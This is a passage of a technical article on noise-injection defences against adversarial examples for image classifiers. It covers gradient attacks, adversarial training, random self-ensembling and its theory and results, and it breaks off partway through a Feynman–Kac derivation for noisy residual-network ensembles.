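# Noise injection as a defence for neural networks: random self-ensembling, noisy residual ensembles and noisy feature mixing

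## Adversarial examples, injected noise and how a defence is tested

Noise injection is a family of methods for protecting neural networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. The methods add random numbers to the input, to the network's internal values or to its weights, during training, in use, or both. Many of them run the same input through the network several times, with fresh noise each time, and combine the predictions. Most of the experiments concern image classification, and the usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of them held back for testing.

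### How an attacker uses the gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these numbers. The network computes a score for each class, and these scores are called logits, written $Z(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an image whose true class is $y$. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

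Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights downhill. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every colour value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

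$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

They also explained why such small changes are enough. Take a linear score with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. Random moves of $\pm\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, so with weights of equal size the typical change is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For 3,072 inputs, the attacker's change is therefore about 55 times as large as the typical random one. Real networks are not linear, but this gap is the basic difficulty for any defence that relies on random noise.

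Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the allowed set after each step. The attack usually starts from a random point in that set. IFGSM, which appears in some papers on noise, is nearly the same attack without the random start.

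Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set the problem up differently. Their attack (C&W) has no fixed size limit and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

with $x+\delta$ still a valid image. The term $f$ reaches its floor once class $t$ leads every other class by the margin $\kappa$, which they set to zero. The constant $c$ sets the weight on misclassification against the weight on staying close to the original. In their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary, so they run a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works. Accuracy at a given $c$ is therefore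 a different quantity from accuracy under a fixed size limit, and the two do not belong in the same column of a table.

A size limit usually takes one of two forms. The maximum norm, $L_\infty$, caps the change to any single colour value, usually at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight brightness levels out of 256. The Euclidean norm, $L_2$, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses an $L_2$ limit of 0.5. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so the 0.5 limit is much stricter for changes spread over the whole image, but it allows far larger changes to a few pixels.

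An ordinary network has almost no resistance at these sizes. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained one with a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly) of 95.0%. Its robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, was 0.00% against 20 steps of PGD. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a replication in which accuracy fell from 94.1% to 0.7% at a limit of 8/255, and to 3.7% at 3/255.

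### Adversarial training, the standard baseline

The defence that every noise method has to beat, or at least add something to, is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attacker finds. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images. With seven PGD steps at 8/255, a wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Because these three figures come from the same network under the same size limit,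 they show that a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is also reported. It is also an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training against $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes for the seven-step version on CIFAR-10 and 780 for ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts arithmetic operations and finds a factor of about nine for ten steps with TRADES, a variant whose loss penalises disagreement between the predictions on the clean and the attacked image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the trained network needs no extra computation to make predictions, whereas a defence that averages over ten noise draws needs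 ten forward passes for each one.

Noise injection has been attractive partly because it needs little compute, but that advantage has shrunk as adversarial training has become faster. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues computes the image gradient in the same backward pass that updates the weights, and it reached 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 785 minutes of training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods in one codebase with identical networks. Against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.5% after 7,027 seconds of training, while the single-step method NuAT scored 50.1% after 2,937 seconds.

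### Three things called robustness

Researchers use "robust" to mean accurate under attack, under random noise, or under natural corruptions such as blur, fog or JPEG compression. The standard corruption benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Noise defences make the three meanings easy to confuse, because training on noise clearly improves accuracy under noise.

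Random noise usually has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a network's prediction. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinary network for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. Gaussian noise had to reach a Euclidean length of 39 to change the prediction on the median image. Adversarial perturbations limited to a length of 0.12, about three hundred times shorter, cut the accuracy of such a network from 75.2% to 41.1%.

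Training on Gaussian noise raised the first number to 74.8 and accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Part of the ImageNet-C gain came from the benchmark's own noise corruptions, but without them accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Under an attack that changed each colour value by at most 0.001, about a thirtieth of the customary CIFAR-10 limit, noise training raised accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%, while adversarial training raised it to 58.5%. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to 29.1%, with the largest losses on fog and contrast.

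Goodfellow and colleagues ran a cleaner control years earlier on MNIST. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. They attributed the small effect of noise to the cancellation described above. A zero-mean random vector has, on average, no component along any particular direction, so most noisy training images are no harder than clean ones.

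Papers disagree on how much adversarial training helps with corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that plain adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images. Robustness also transfers unevenly from one corruption to another. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which shapes the noise in hidden layers to match a given disturbance, Gaussian and impulse noise were largely interchangeable but did little or nothing against elastic distortion. It is therefore sensible to measure each kind of robustness separately, as *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) does with clean, attacked and corrupted images,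 and to read a claim of "robustness" as covering only the kind tested.

### Where the noise goes, and when

A noise layer adds random numbers to its input $h$, typically giving $h + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is Gaussian and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The layer can be placed at the network's input or among its features, the intermediate values inside the network. Some methods perturb the weights instead. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* found that noise in earlier layers tended to help more against attacks than noise in later ones, though adversarial training was generally stronger than either.

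Noise during training changes the weights that the network ends up with. Noise at test time changes what the attacker faces. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add it at both times, partly because a network that has trained on noise classifies noisy inputs better. An ablation by Ye and colleagues shows how much the pairing can matter. They started from an adversarially trained network that scored 47.0% under AutoAttack, and adding input noise only at test time lowered that to 39.0%. When they froze the network and trained small inserted modules under noise, the score rose to 70.0%, and it dropped to 37.4% once they switched the noise off at test time. (The noisy and noiseless versions faced slightly different forms of AutoAttack.)

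The main methods differ in both respects. Residual networks, which appear in the second row, are made of blocks that each add a correction to their input.

| Method | Place of the noise | Time | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random self-ensemble (RSE) | Input and features | Training and test | Averages predictions over noise draws |
| Noisy residual ensembles | Features, in the residual blocks | Training and test | Combines noise with adversarial training |
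| Parametric noise injection (PNI) | Weights or features | Training and test | Learns the size of the noise |
| Learn2Perturb | Features | Training and test | Alternates updates of noise and weights |
| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Features | Test only | Drops some features at random, rescales the rest |
| Noisy feature mixup | Input or features | Training only | Mixes pairs of examples and adds noise |
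| Randomized smoothing | Input | Usually training and test | Takes a vote and proves a safe radius |

### Attacking a network that changes at every pass

A test must also specify what the attacker knows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defence, including the distribution of the noise, but not the particular noise that the defender will draw. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, a survey by Silva and Najafirad (2020), describes a query-only attacker, who can only send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the class scores. An attacker without access to the target network can also build adversarial examples on a substitute network, and these may fool the target too. Against the adversarially trained network of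 Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy left accuracy at 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the attack was run directly on the target.

That ordering is expected, because a white-box attacker can do everything the others can. If queries or borrowed examples do more damage than the gradient attack, the gradient attack has probably failed for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues treat this as a symptom of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Other symptoms they look for are one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks that fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

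Test-time noise can produce gradient masking almost by accident. Let $\xi$ be all the noise drawn in one forward pass, and $L(x,\xi)$ the resulting loss at image $x$. Fresh noise shifts the intermediate values and switches some units on and others off, which changes the gradient with respect to the image. Two gradient computations at the same image therefore give different results. An attacker who follows one of these gradients increases the loss for one noise draw, but the defender will classify the image with another.

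What the attacker needs is a single change that works for most draws, and the natural target is the expected loss. Its gradient is available through an identity, valid whenever one may swap the derivative and the average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\xi[L(x,\xi)] = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla_x L(x,\xi)] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(x,\xi_k)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network $K$ times, averages the gradients and takes a PGD step along the mean. This gradient averaging is usually called expectation over transformation (EOT), and Athalye and colleagues used it to break randomized defences in 2018. If the defender averages probabilities over draws, the attacker can do the same and differentiate the loss of that average, which differs slightly from the average of the losses.

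Averaging gradients over $K$ draws takes $K$ times the computation per step. Ye and colleagues note that the expected squared error of the averaged gradient is $V/K$, where $V$ is the variance of a single gradient around the mean gradient $\mu$. The number of draws needed for a given relative precision is therefore proportional to $V/\|\mu\|^2$. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the cosine between gradients from different draws, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.001 with their trained modules.

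If all gradients at an image had the same length and an average cosine $\rho$, the relative squared error would be $(1-\rho)/(\rho K)$. Ten draws would reduce it to 0.13 in the first case, while the second would need about 8,000 draws to reach the same error. This is a rough guide at best, because an attack can succeed with a poor estimate when the errors also average out over many steps. A cosine near zero also does not show whether the defence is sound. It may mean that no single change raises the loss for most draws, which would be real protection, or that such changes exist but the gradient is a bad way to find them.

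Researchers disagree about what injected noise achieves. Supporters of random self-ensembling argue that one noisy network acts as a large ensemble, and that averaging over random draws of the noise gives steadier predictions. Supporters of noisy residual ensembles make the more modest claim that noise adds some benefit to adversarial training. Advocates of learned noise think that training should set its size and shape. Noisy feature mixing is intended only as a training aid, and the finished network is an ordinary deterministic one. Randomized smoothing gives up some accuracy for a certificate, a proof that no change below a given size can alter a particular prediction. Sceptics think that, certificates aside, much of the measured gain comes from gradient masking and shrinks once the attacker averages over the draws.

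## Random self-ensembling, or one network averaged over many noise draws

An ensemble of several networks is usually harder to fool than any one of them, but it requires training and storing every member. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, give the example of AlexNet, an early image classifier that takes up 240 MB, so a hundred copies would need 24 GB. It is also hard to find many networks that differ from each other but are about equally accurate. The paper's method, random self-ensembling (RSE), gets every member from a single set of weights.

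Random self-ensembling puts a noise layer before every convolution, the operation that slides small filters across an image or a grid of features. The function $f_\xi(w,x)$ gives the class probabilities for an input $x$ under a noise draw $\xi$, where $w$ are the network's weights. Each value of $\xi$ gives a slightly different classifier, so one network provides an unlimited number of models without using extra memory. But these models all share the same weights, so they probably have more mistakes in common than separately trained networks do.

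### The algorithm

Most of the experiments use VGG16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers with a few ordinary layers on top. Training differs from the usual procedure only in the second step:

1. Take a training image $x$ and its class $y$.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise for every noise layer.
3. Run the image through the noisy network and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights through that same noisy pass, and update the weights.

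To classify a new image, the defender runs it through the network $n$ times with fresh noise each time, adds up the probabilities class by class, and picks the class with the largest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{\xi_j}(w,x)_k$$

Dividing the total by $n$ would give an average without changing the winning class. Summing differs slightly from a majority vote, because a draw that gives a class a probability of 0.99 counts for more than one that gives it 0.51.

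For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 at the inner layers, and the defender averages over 50 draws. With colour values between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels out of 255. The input noise typically has a Euclidean length of about 11 over the whole image, while many of the adversarial changes in the experiments below have a length under 1.

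These settings come from Liu (2018), the conference version of the paper. The 2017 preprint gives 0.4 for the input noise but has an identical table of results, so the later figure is presumably a correction or a change of scale. In both versions, the authors tried several noise levels and found that more noise made the network more robust to strong attacks but less accurate under very weak ones.

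### Training on one draw, predicting with many

The network trains on single draws but predicts with an average, and it isn't obvious that weights suited to the first job also suit the second. Liu and colleagues close this gap with Jensen's inequality, in an argument that they take from Noh, You and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise*. For a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. Minus the logarithm is convex. If $p_\xi$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class under draw $\xi$, then

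$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log p_\xi] \;\geq\; -\log \mathbb{E}_\xi[p_\xi]$$

The left side is the loss that training minimises, and the right side is the cross-entropy of a predictor that averages over all possible noise draws. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on that predictor's cross-entropy.

Suppose there are only two equally likely noise draws, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true class. The training loss is the mean of 0.105 and 1.204, or 0.655. The averaged predictor gives the true class a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.511. Whenever the training loss on an image is below $\log 2$, about 0.693, the average probability of the true class must exceed one half, so the averaged prediction is correct. The training loss in the example is below this threshold, so the averaged prediction is correct even though one draw gives the true class a probability of only 0.3.

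The preprint adds a step to the chain, replacing the true class on the right side with the predicted class. This step is uninformative because the predicted class has the largest average probability by definition, whether or not it is correct.

The bound justifies the averaging but does not explain any robustness. It holds even for a network with no noise, where the two sides are equal. It also holds at an attacked image, but training has made the left side small only at the training images.

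Noh and colleagues show that the bound becomes tighter if each training step uses several draws and averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm. RSE uses one draw per image per step, which gives the loosest bound. They studied ordinary accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On a wide residual network with a dropout rate of 0.5, going from one draw to eight reduced the error from 3.88% to 3.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.12% to 17.63% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Running four times as many single-draw iterations raised the error to 4.48% and 20.70% respectively, so the gain did not come simply from more computation.

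It is unclear whether a tighter bound would help under attack, and it might hurt. The gap between the two sides of the bound is roughly $\mathrm{Var}(p_\xi)/(2\bar{p}^2)$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the true class. Training on single draws therefore penalises the network for disagreement between draws. Tightening the bound removes part of this penalty, which a defender might prefer to keep.

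### The curvature penalty

The second argument in the paper does concern robustness. It asks what noise adds to the training loss when the noise is small. Write the loss on one image as a function $\ell(\xi)$ of the noise, with $\ell(0)$ the loss when there is none, and expand it to second order:

$$\ell(\xi) \approx \ell(0) + \xi^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\top} H\, \xi$$

Here $g$ is the gradient with respect to the noise, and $H$ is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives. At the input layer these are the same as the derivatives with respect to the image. Now average over draws, supposing that the entries of $\xi$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The term with $g$ vanishes. In the last term, the products of two different entries average to zero and each squared entry averages to $\sigma^2$, so only the diagonal of $H$ survives:

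$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\ell(\xi)] \approx \ell(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$ and measures the total curvature of the loss. Training with small noise is therefore approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on curvature.

A linear model with one input shows this exactly. Let the model predict $wx$ with $w = 3$, let the loss be $(wx - y)^2$, and add noise with standard deviation 0.1 to $x$. The second derivative of the loss with respect to $x$ is $2w^2 = 18$, so the penalty is $0.005 \times 18 = 0.09$. Direct calculation gives the same answer:

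$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w(x+\xi)-y)^2\right] = (wx-y)^2 + w^2\sigma^2 = (wx-y)^2 + 0.09$$

This is exact because a squared loss's derivatives beyond the second are zero. The penalty is proportional to $w^2$, so adding noise to the input of a linear model has the same effect as the familiar penalty on large weights. If the only training example were $x=1$, $y=3$, the best weight would fall from 3 to about 2.97.

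The preprint mistakenly uses the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the sum of its squared entries) in place of the trace. In this example, that would give $0.005 \times 18^2 = 1.62$ instead of 0.09.

### Curvature is not a Lipschitz constant

Liu and colleagues go further and identify the penalty with the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This is the smallest $K$ for which

$$|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| \leq K\,\|x - x'\|$$

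holds for every pair of images. A small Lipschitz constant would be real protection, because no small change to an image could then raise the loss by much. On this reading, noise layers buy robustness directly, and the variance of the noise sets how much of it the network gets.

The step from the trace to the Lipschitz constant relies on the loss being convex. Otherwise, upward curvature in one direction can cancel downward curvature in another. For example, the Hessian of $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ has a trace of zero everywhere, although the function is curved in both directions. A convex function has no downward curvature, so a small trace means the curvature is small in every direction.

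Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, nearly satisfy this. Within any region of image space where no unit switches on or off, the logits are linear functions of the image. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses this linearity to write the Hessian in closed form. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so within each region it is also convex in the image. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) used this in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* to prove that the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at almost every image.

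But "almost any" leaves out the boundaries between regions, where convexity fails. The function $-\max(0,x)$ has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at $x=0$, where its slope drops from 0 to $-1$, and the slope of a convex function never drops. Deep networks have many such downward bends because they multiply the outputs of ReLU units by negative weights. If the loss for the class "ship" were convex in the image, a half-and-half blend of any two images with low loss for that class would also have low loss, which is unreasonable to expect of photographs.

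Convexity would not be enough anyway, because a Lipschitz constant limits the slope, while the Hessian measures how quickly the slope changes. A steep straight line, for example, is convex and has no curvature, but its Lipschitz constant is large.

One can see how loosely the penalty is tied to robustness in the case of two classes. Let $p$ be the probability of the true class and $u$ the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Within one linear region,

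$$\|\nabla_x \ell\| = (1-p)\,\|u\|, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(H) = p(1-p)\,\|u\|^2$$

Both shrink as the network becomes more confident. If the true class leads by 2 logits on an image, multiplying all the logits by 5 cuts the trace by a factor of about ninety, but changes neither the predictions nor the distance to the nearest misclassified image. A network could therefore reduce the penalty just by becoming overconfident.

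This trick doesn't work in actual training with large noise, because some draws push the image across the boundary between classes, where an overconfident network incurs a large loss. The expansion doesn't capture this because it only applies to very small noise, and an input noise of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too large. So the noisy loss probably improves robustness more than the second-order formula implies, but the paper's claim that noise is "equivalent" to Lipschitz regularization does not follow.

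Adversarial training penalises slope much more directly. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same first and last authors, expands the adversarial training loss to first order and obtains the ordinary loss plus $\gamma\|\nabla_x \ell\|$, where $\gamma$ is the size limit of the attack. (For a maximum-norm limit, the norm of the gradient is the sum of its absolute values.) In the linear model, the gap between the two penalties grows with the number of inputs. With one input of weight 3, a perfect fit and a change of at most 0.1, the attacker raises the squared loss by $(3 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.09$, the same as the noise does on average. With 3,072 such inputs, the noise adds an average of 3,072 times 0.09, while the attacker adds $3{,}072^2$ times 0.09.

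Both penalties are also limited because training can apply them only at the training images. Yao and colleagues measured slope and curvature for ordinary, undefended networks on CIFAR-10. In a small convolutional network trained with batches of 16, the norm of the input gradient rose from 0.05 on training images to 20.41 on test images, and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian rose from 2.69 to 200.7. The follow-up paper reports a similar problem with adversarial training, which controls the local Lipschitz value on the training set but leaves it very large on the CIFAR-10 test set.

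### Removing the noise from one phase

The theory does not establish how much the noise contributes at each stage, so Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary VGG16 network with versions that had noise only during training, only at test time, or at both times.

Adding noise only at test time cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained VGG16 on unaltered images from 92% to about 20%, even when predictions were averaged over many noise draws. The network must therefore train with the noise it will later use. A network trained with noise but tested without it was usable, but its accuracy fell under weaker attacks than the full method could withstand.

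Switching off the noise in the second comparison removes both the averaging and the randomness that the attacker has to deal with, so the experiment doesn't quite establish the authors' conclusion that averaging at test time is important.

Using noise in both training and testing does not always improve robustness. In a control experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a network from scratch with adversarial training, Gaussian input noise and small extra modules, and kept the noise on at test time. It scored 46.0% under AutoAttack, against 47.0% for plain adversarial training without noise, though its clean accuracy was about two points higher, at 84.2%. The setup differs from RSE in several ways, such as adding noise only at the input and using a single draw per prediction, so the result does not refute RSE. It suggests that RSE needs matching noise in training and testing to work at all, but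 that something else must explain any gain in robustness.

### Results under the C&W attack

The main test used the untargeted C&W attack, which is harder to defend against because it accepts any wrong class. The attacker knows the weights and that the network is random. *Adv-BNN* describes a form of gradient averaging for such networks that takes little compute. The attack uses one new noise draw at each step, so the errors partly cancel over the course of the attack.

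Liu and colleagues fixed the constant $c$, the attack's weight on misclassification, and counted an image as correct if the network classified the original correctly and the attack found no adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16 they obtained these accuracies:

| Value of $c$ | No defence | Adversarial training with FGSM | Defensive distillation | Bounded ReLU with noisy training images | RSE |
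|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.38% | 27.00% | 49.88% | 75.06% | 90.00% |
| 0.03 | 8.93% | 9.81% | 17.69% | 47.93% | 86.06% |
| 0.06 | 5.06% | 4.13% | 4.56% | 30.94% | 79.44% |
| 0.1 | 3.56% | 3.69% | 3.13% | 20.69% | 67.19% |
| 0.2 | 2.19% | 1.44% | 1.44% | 13.50% | 34.75% |

The margins are far too large to be due to chance. All the figures are consistent with a test on 1,600 images, which would give a standard error of about one percentage point.

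The defences RSE was compared with were weak, though. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and Liu and colleagues mention that it fails against the C&W attack. Their adversarial training used one-step FGSM examples with perturbations of size 0.1 to 0.3, roughly three to ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and did no better than no defence. The second-best defence also uses noise. It caps the output of each ReLU unit and trains on images with Gaussian noise of 0.05, but adds no noise inside the network or at test time. The table is therefore good evidence that RSE improves on a milder use of noise, but provides little evidence of how it compares with good adversarial training.

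Comparing different networks at the same $c$ is also questionable, because the attack measures misclassification by a difference between logits. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten would not change any of its predictions, but it would have the same effect on the attack as dividing $c$ by ten. A defence that produces smaller logits therefore looks more robust in such a table than it is, and training on heavy noise may well make logits smaller.

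The paper also compares the networks at equal distortion, a more convincing test because the scale of the logits matters less. At an average Euclidean distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against the undefended network and on about 20% against RSE. This distortion is still fairly small, less than half the $L_2$ limit of 0.5 that some later papers use.

RSE also performed best in two other tests, one using ResNeXt, a kind of residual network, on CIFAR-10, and the other using a small network on STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel images. The second-best defence in the table helped on ResNeXt but did worse than no defence on STL-10.

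The evidence on targeted attacks is much more limited, since it comes from one image of a ship. The experiment measured how much the attack had to change the image for it to be classified as each of the nine other classes. RSE required the largest change for six of them, including 31.90 for "dog" against 7.99 without a defence. For "horse" the two figures were almost equal, at 9.45 and 9.22.

### How many draws

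To isolate the effect of averaging, Liu and colleagues kept the trained network and its noise level fixed and compared predictions averaged over 50 noise draws with predictions from one. They used the strongest noise in their range, 0.2 at the input and 0.1 inside the network. For $c$ below 0.4, averaging raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

Most of that gain comes from the first few draws. On unaltered images, accuracy hardly changed after about ten. With weaker noise the draws agree more often, so averaging helped less and levelled off sooner. The paper recommends ten draws where running time matters, although its main results use fifty.

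Under strong attacks the effect reversed. Once $c$ exceeded 1, which corresponded to an average distortion above 0.93, a single draw was more accurate than the average of fifty. They conjecture that by then the attack has fooled most of the noisy models, so the average is reliably wrong while a single draw is still occasionally right. This fits the results, but they did not test it. The reversal also means that the best number of draws depends on the strength of the attack, which a defender usually doesn't know.

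### Against PGD adversarial training

The most important comparison appeared only in the conference version, in one graph and a few lines. The authors trained VGG16 with the method of Mądry and colleagues, using PGD examples with a maximum-norm limit of 8/256, and plotted its accuracy alongside RSE's for distortions from 0 to 0.05. They describe adversarial training as "only slightly better" and about ten times slower to train.

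That is a respectable result for a method that uses no adversarial examples in training. However, it saves compute only during training, and for a model that serves many users, running ten to fifty passes per prediction could soon use more compute than training saved.

In *Adv-BNN*, Liu and colleagues report that an adversarially trained VGG network scored 31.1% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a maximum-norm limit of 0.035, slightly above 8/255. Their new method, which combines adversarial training with noise on the weights, scored 45.4%. They say it beat both adversarial training and RSE by 14 points, which implies that RSE also scored about 31%.

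They also measured how well adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, dividing the accuracy lost to examples made on a different network by the accuracy lost to examples made on the target itself. This ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6 among RSE, adversarial training and the new method, and about 0.85 between an ordinary network and one with noisy weights but no adversarial training. The defended networks thus share a good part of their weaknesses, but less than the undefended ones do.

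By then the authors no longer thought RSE used noise in the best way. They describe it as adding noise "blindly" to all the layers, with a variance the user has to choose in advance. Their new method beat both of its components, which persuaded them that noise and adversarial training contribute separately to robustness and that a defender should use both.

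## Noisy ensembles of residual networks, which add noise to adversarial training

In *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) add Gaussian noise after every block of a residual network, train several of these noisy networks together on adversarial examples, and average their outputs. They argue that an ordinary classifier is fragile because its output changes too abruptly between similar images, and that adding noise makes these changes more gradual. They present noise as an addition to adversarial training. Without that training, their noisy networks misclassified almost every attacked image.

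The design comes from the theory of differential equations. The derivation shows what the noise would do in an ideal case and where the actual ensemble differs.

### A residual network as a flow

A residual block takes a list of feature values $x_l$ and adds a correction to it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, w_l), \qquad l = 0, 1, \dots, L-1$$

Here $L$ is the number of blocks and $w_l$ are the weights of block $l$. After the last block, a linear layer and a softmax turn the features into class probabilities. Call this final step $f$. (Real networks also change the number of features at a few points, which the derivation ignores.)

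Now treat depth as time. The whole pass takes one unit of time, so each block takes $\Delta t = 1/L$. Writing the correction as $F = \Delta t\,\bar F$ gives

$$x(t+\Delta t) = x(t) + \Delta t\,\bar F(x(t), t)$$

This is Euler's method for the differential equation $dx/dt = \bar F(x,t)$. The method computes the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line at that velocity for a short time, and repeats. The weights determine the velocity, and therefore the path the image takes through the space of features.

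The next step moves from the particle to the classifier. Let $u(x,t)$ be the class probabilities that a particle will end up with if it is at position $x$ at time $t$. At the end of the journey $u(x,1) = f(x)$, and at the start $u(x,0)$ is the complete network. A particle's final prediction stays the same all along its path, so $u$ is constant along the path, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \bar F \cdot \nabla u = 0$$

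This is a transport equation, which also describes a current carrying dye without mixing it. If the flow pulls nearby points apart, the network's output can change sharply over a tiny distance. For example, with one feature and velocity $\bar F = 5x$, a particle that starts at $x$ finishes at $e^5 x$, so $u(x,0) = f(e^5x)$, which is about 148 times as steep at the origin as $f$. Wang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this kind of irregularity.

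### Diffusion and the Feynman–Kac formula

Their remedy is to let the dye spread as well as move. They add a diffusion term to the equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \bar F \cdot \nabla u + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \Delta u = 0, \qquad u(x,1) = f(x)$$

The Laplacian $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$ along each coordinate, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the diffusion. When there is no current, $u(x,0)$ is $f$ blurred by a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, the blurred version rises gradually, with a maximum slope of about $0.4/\sigma$. Too much diffusion also blurs distinctions that the classifier needs, so choosing $\sigma$ involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

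Nobody can solve this equation on a grid in thousands of dimensions. The Feynman–Kac formula avoids the grid by writing the solution as an average over random paths:

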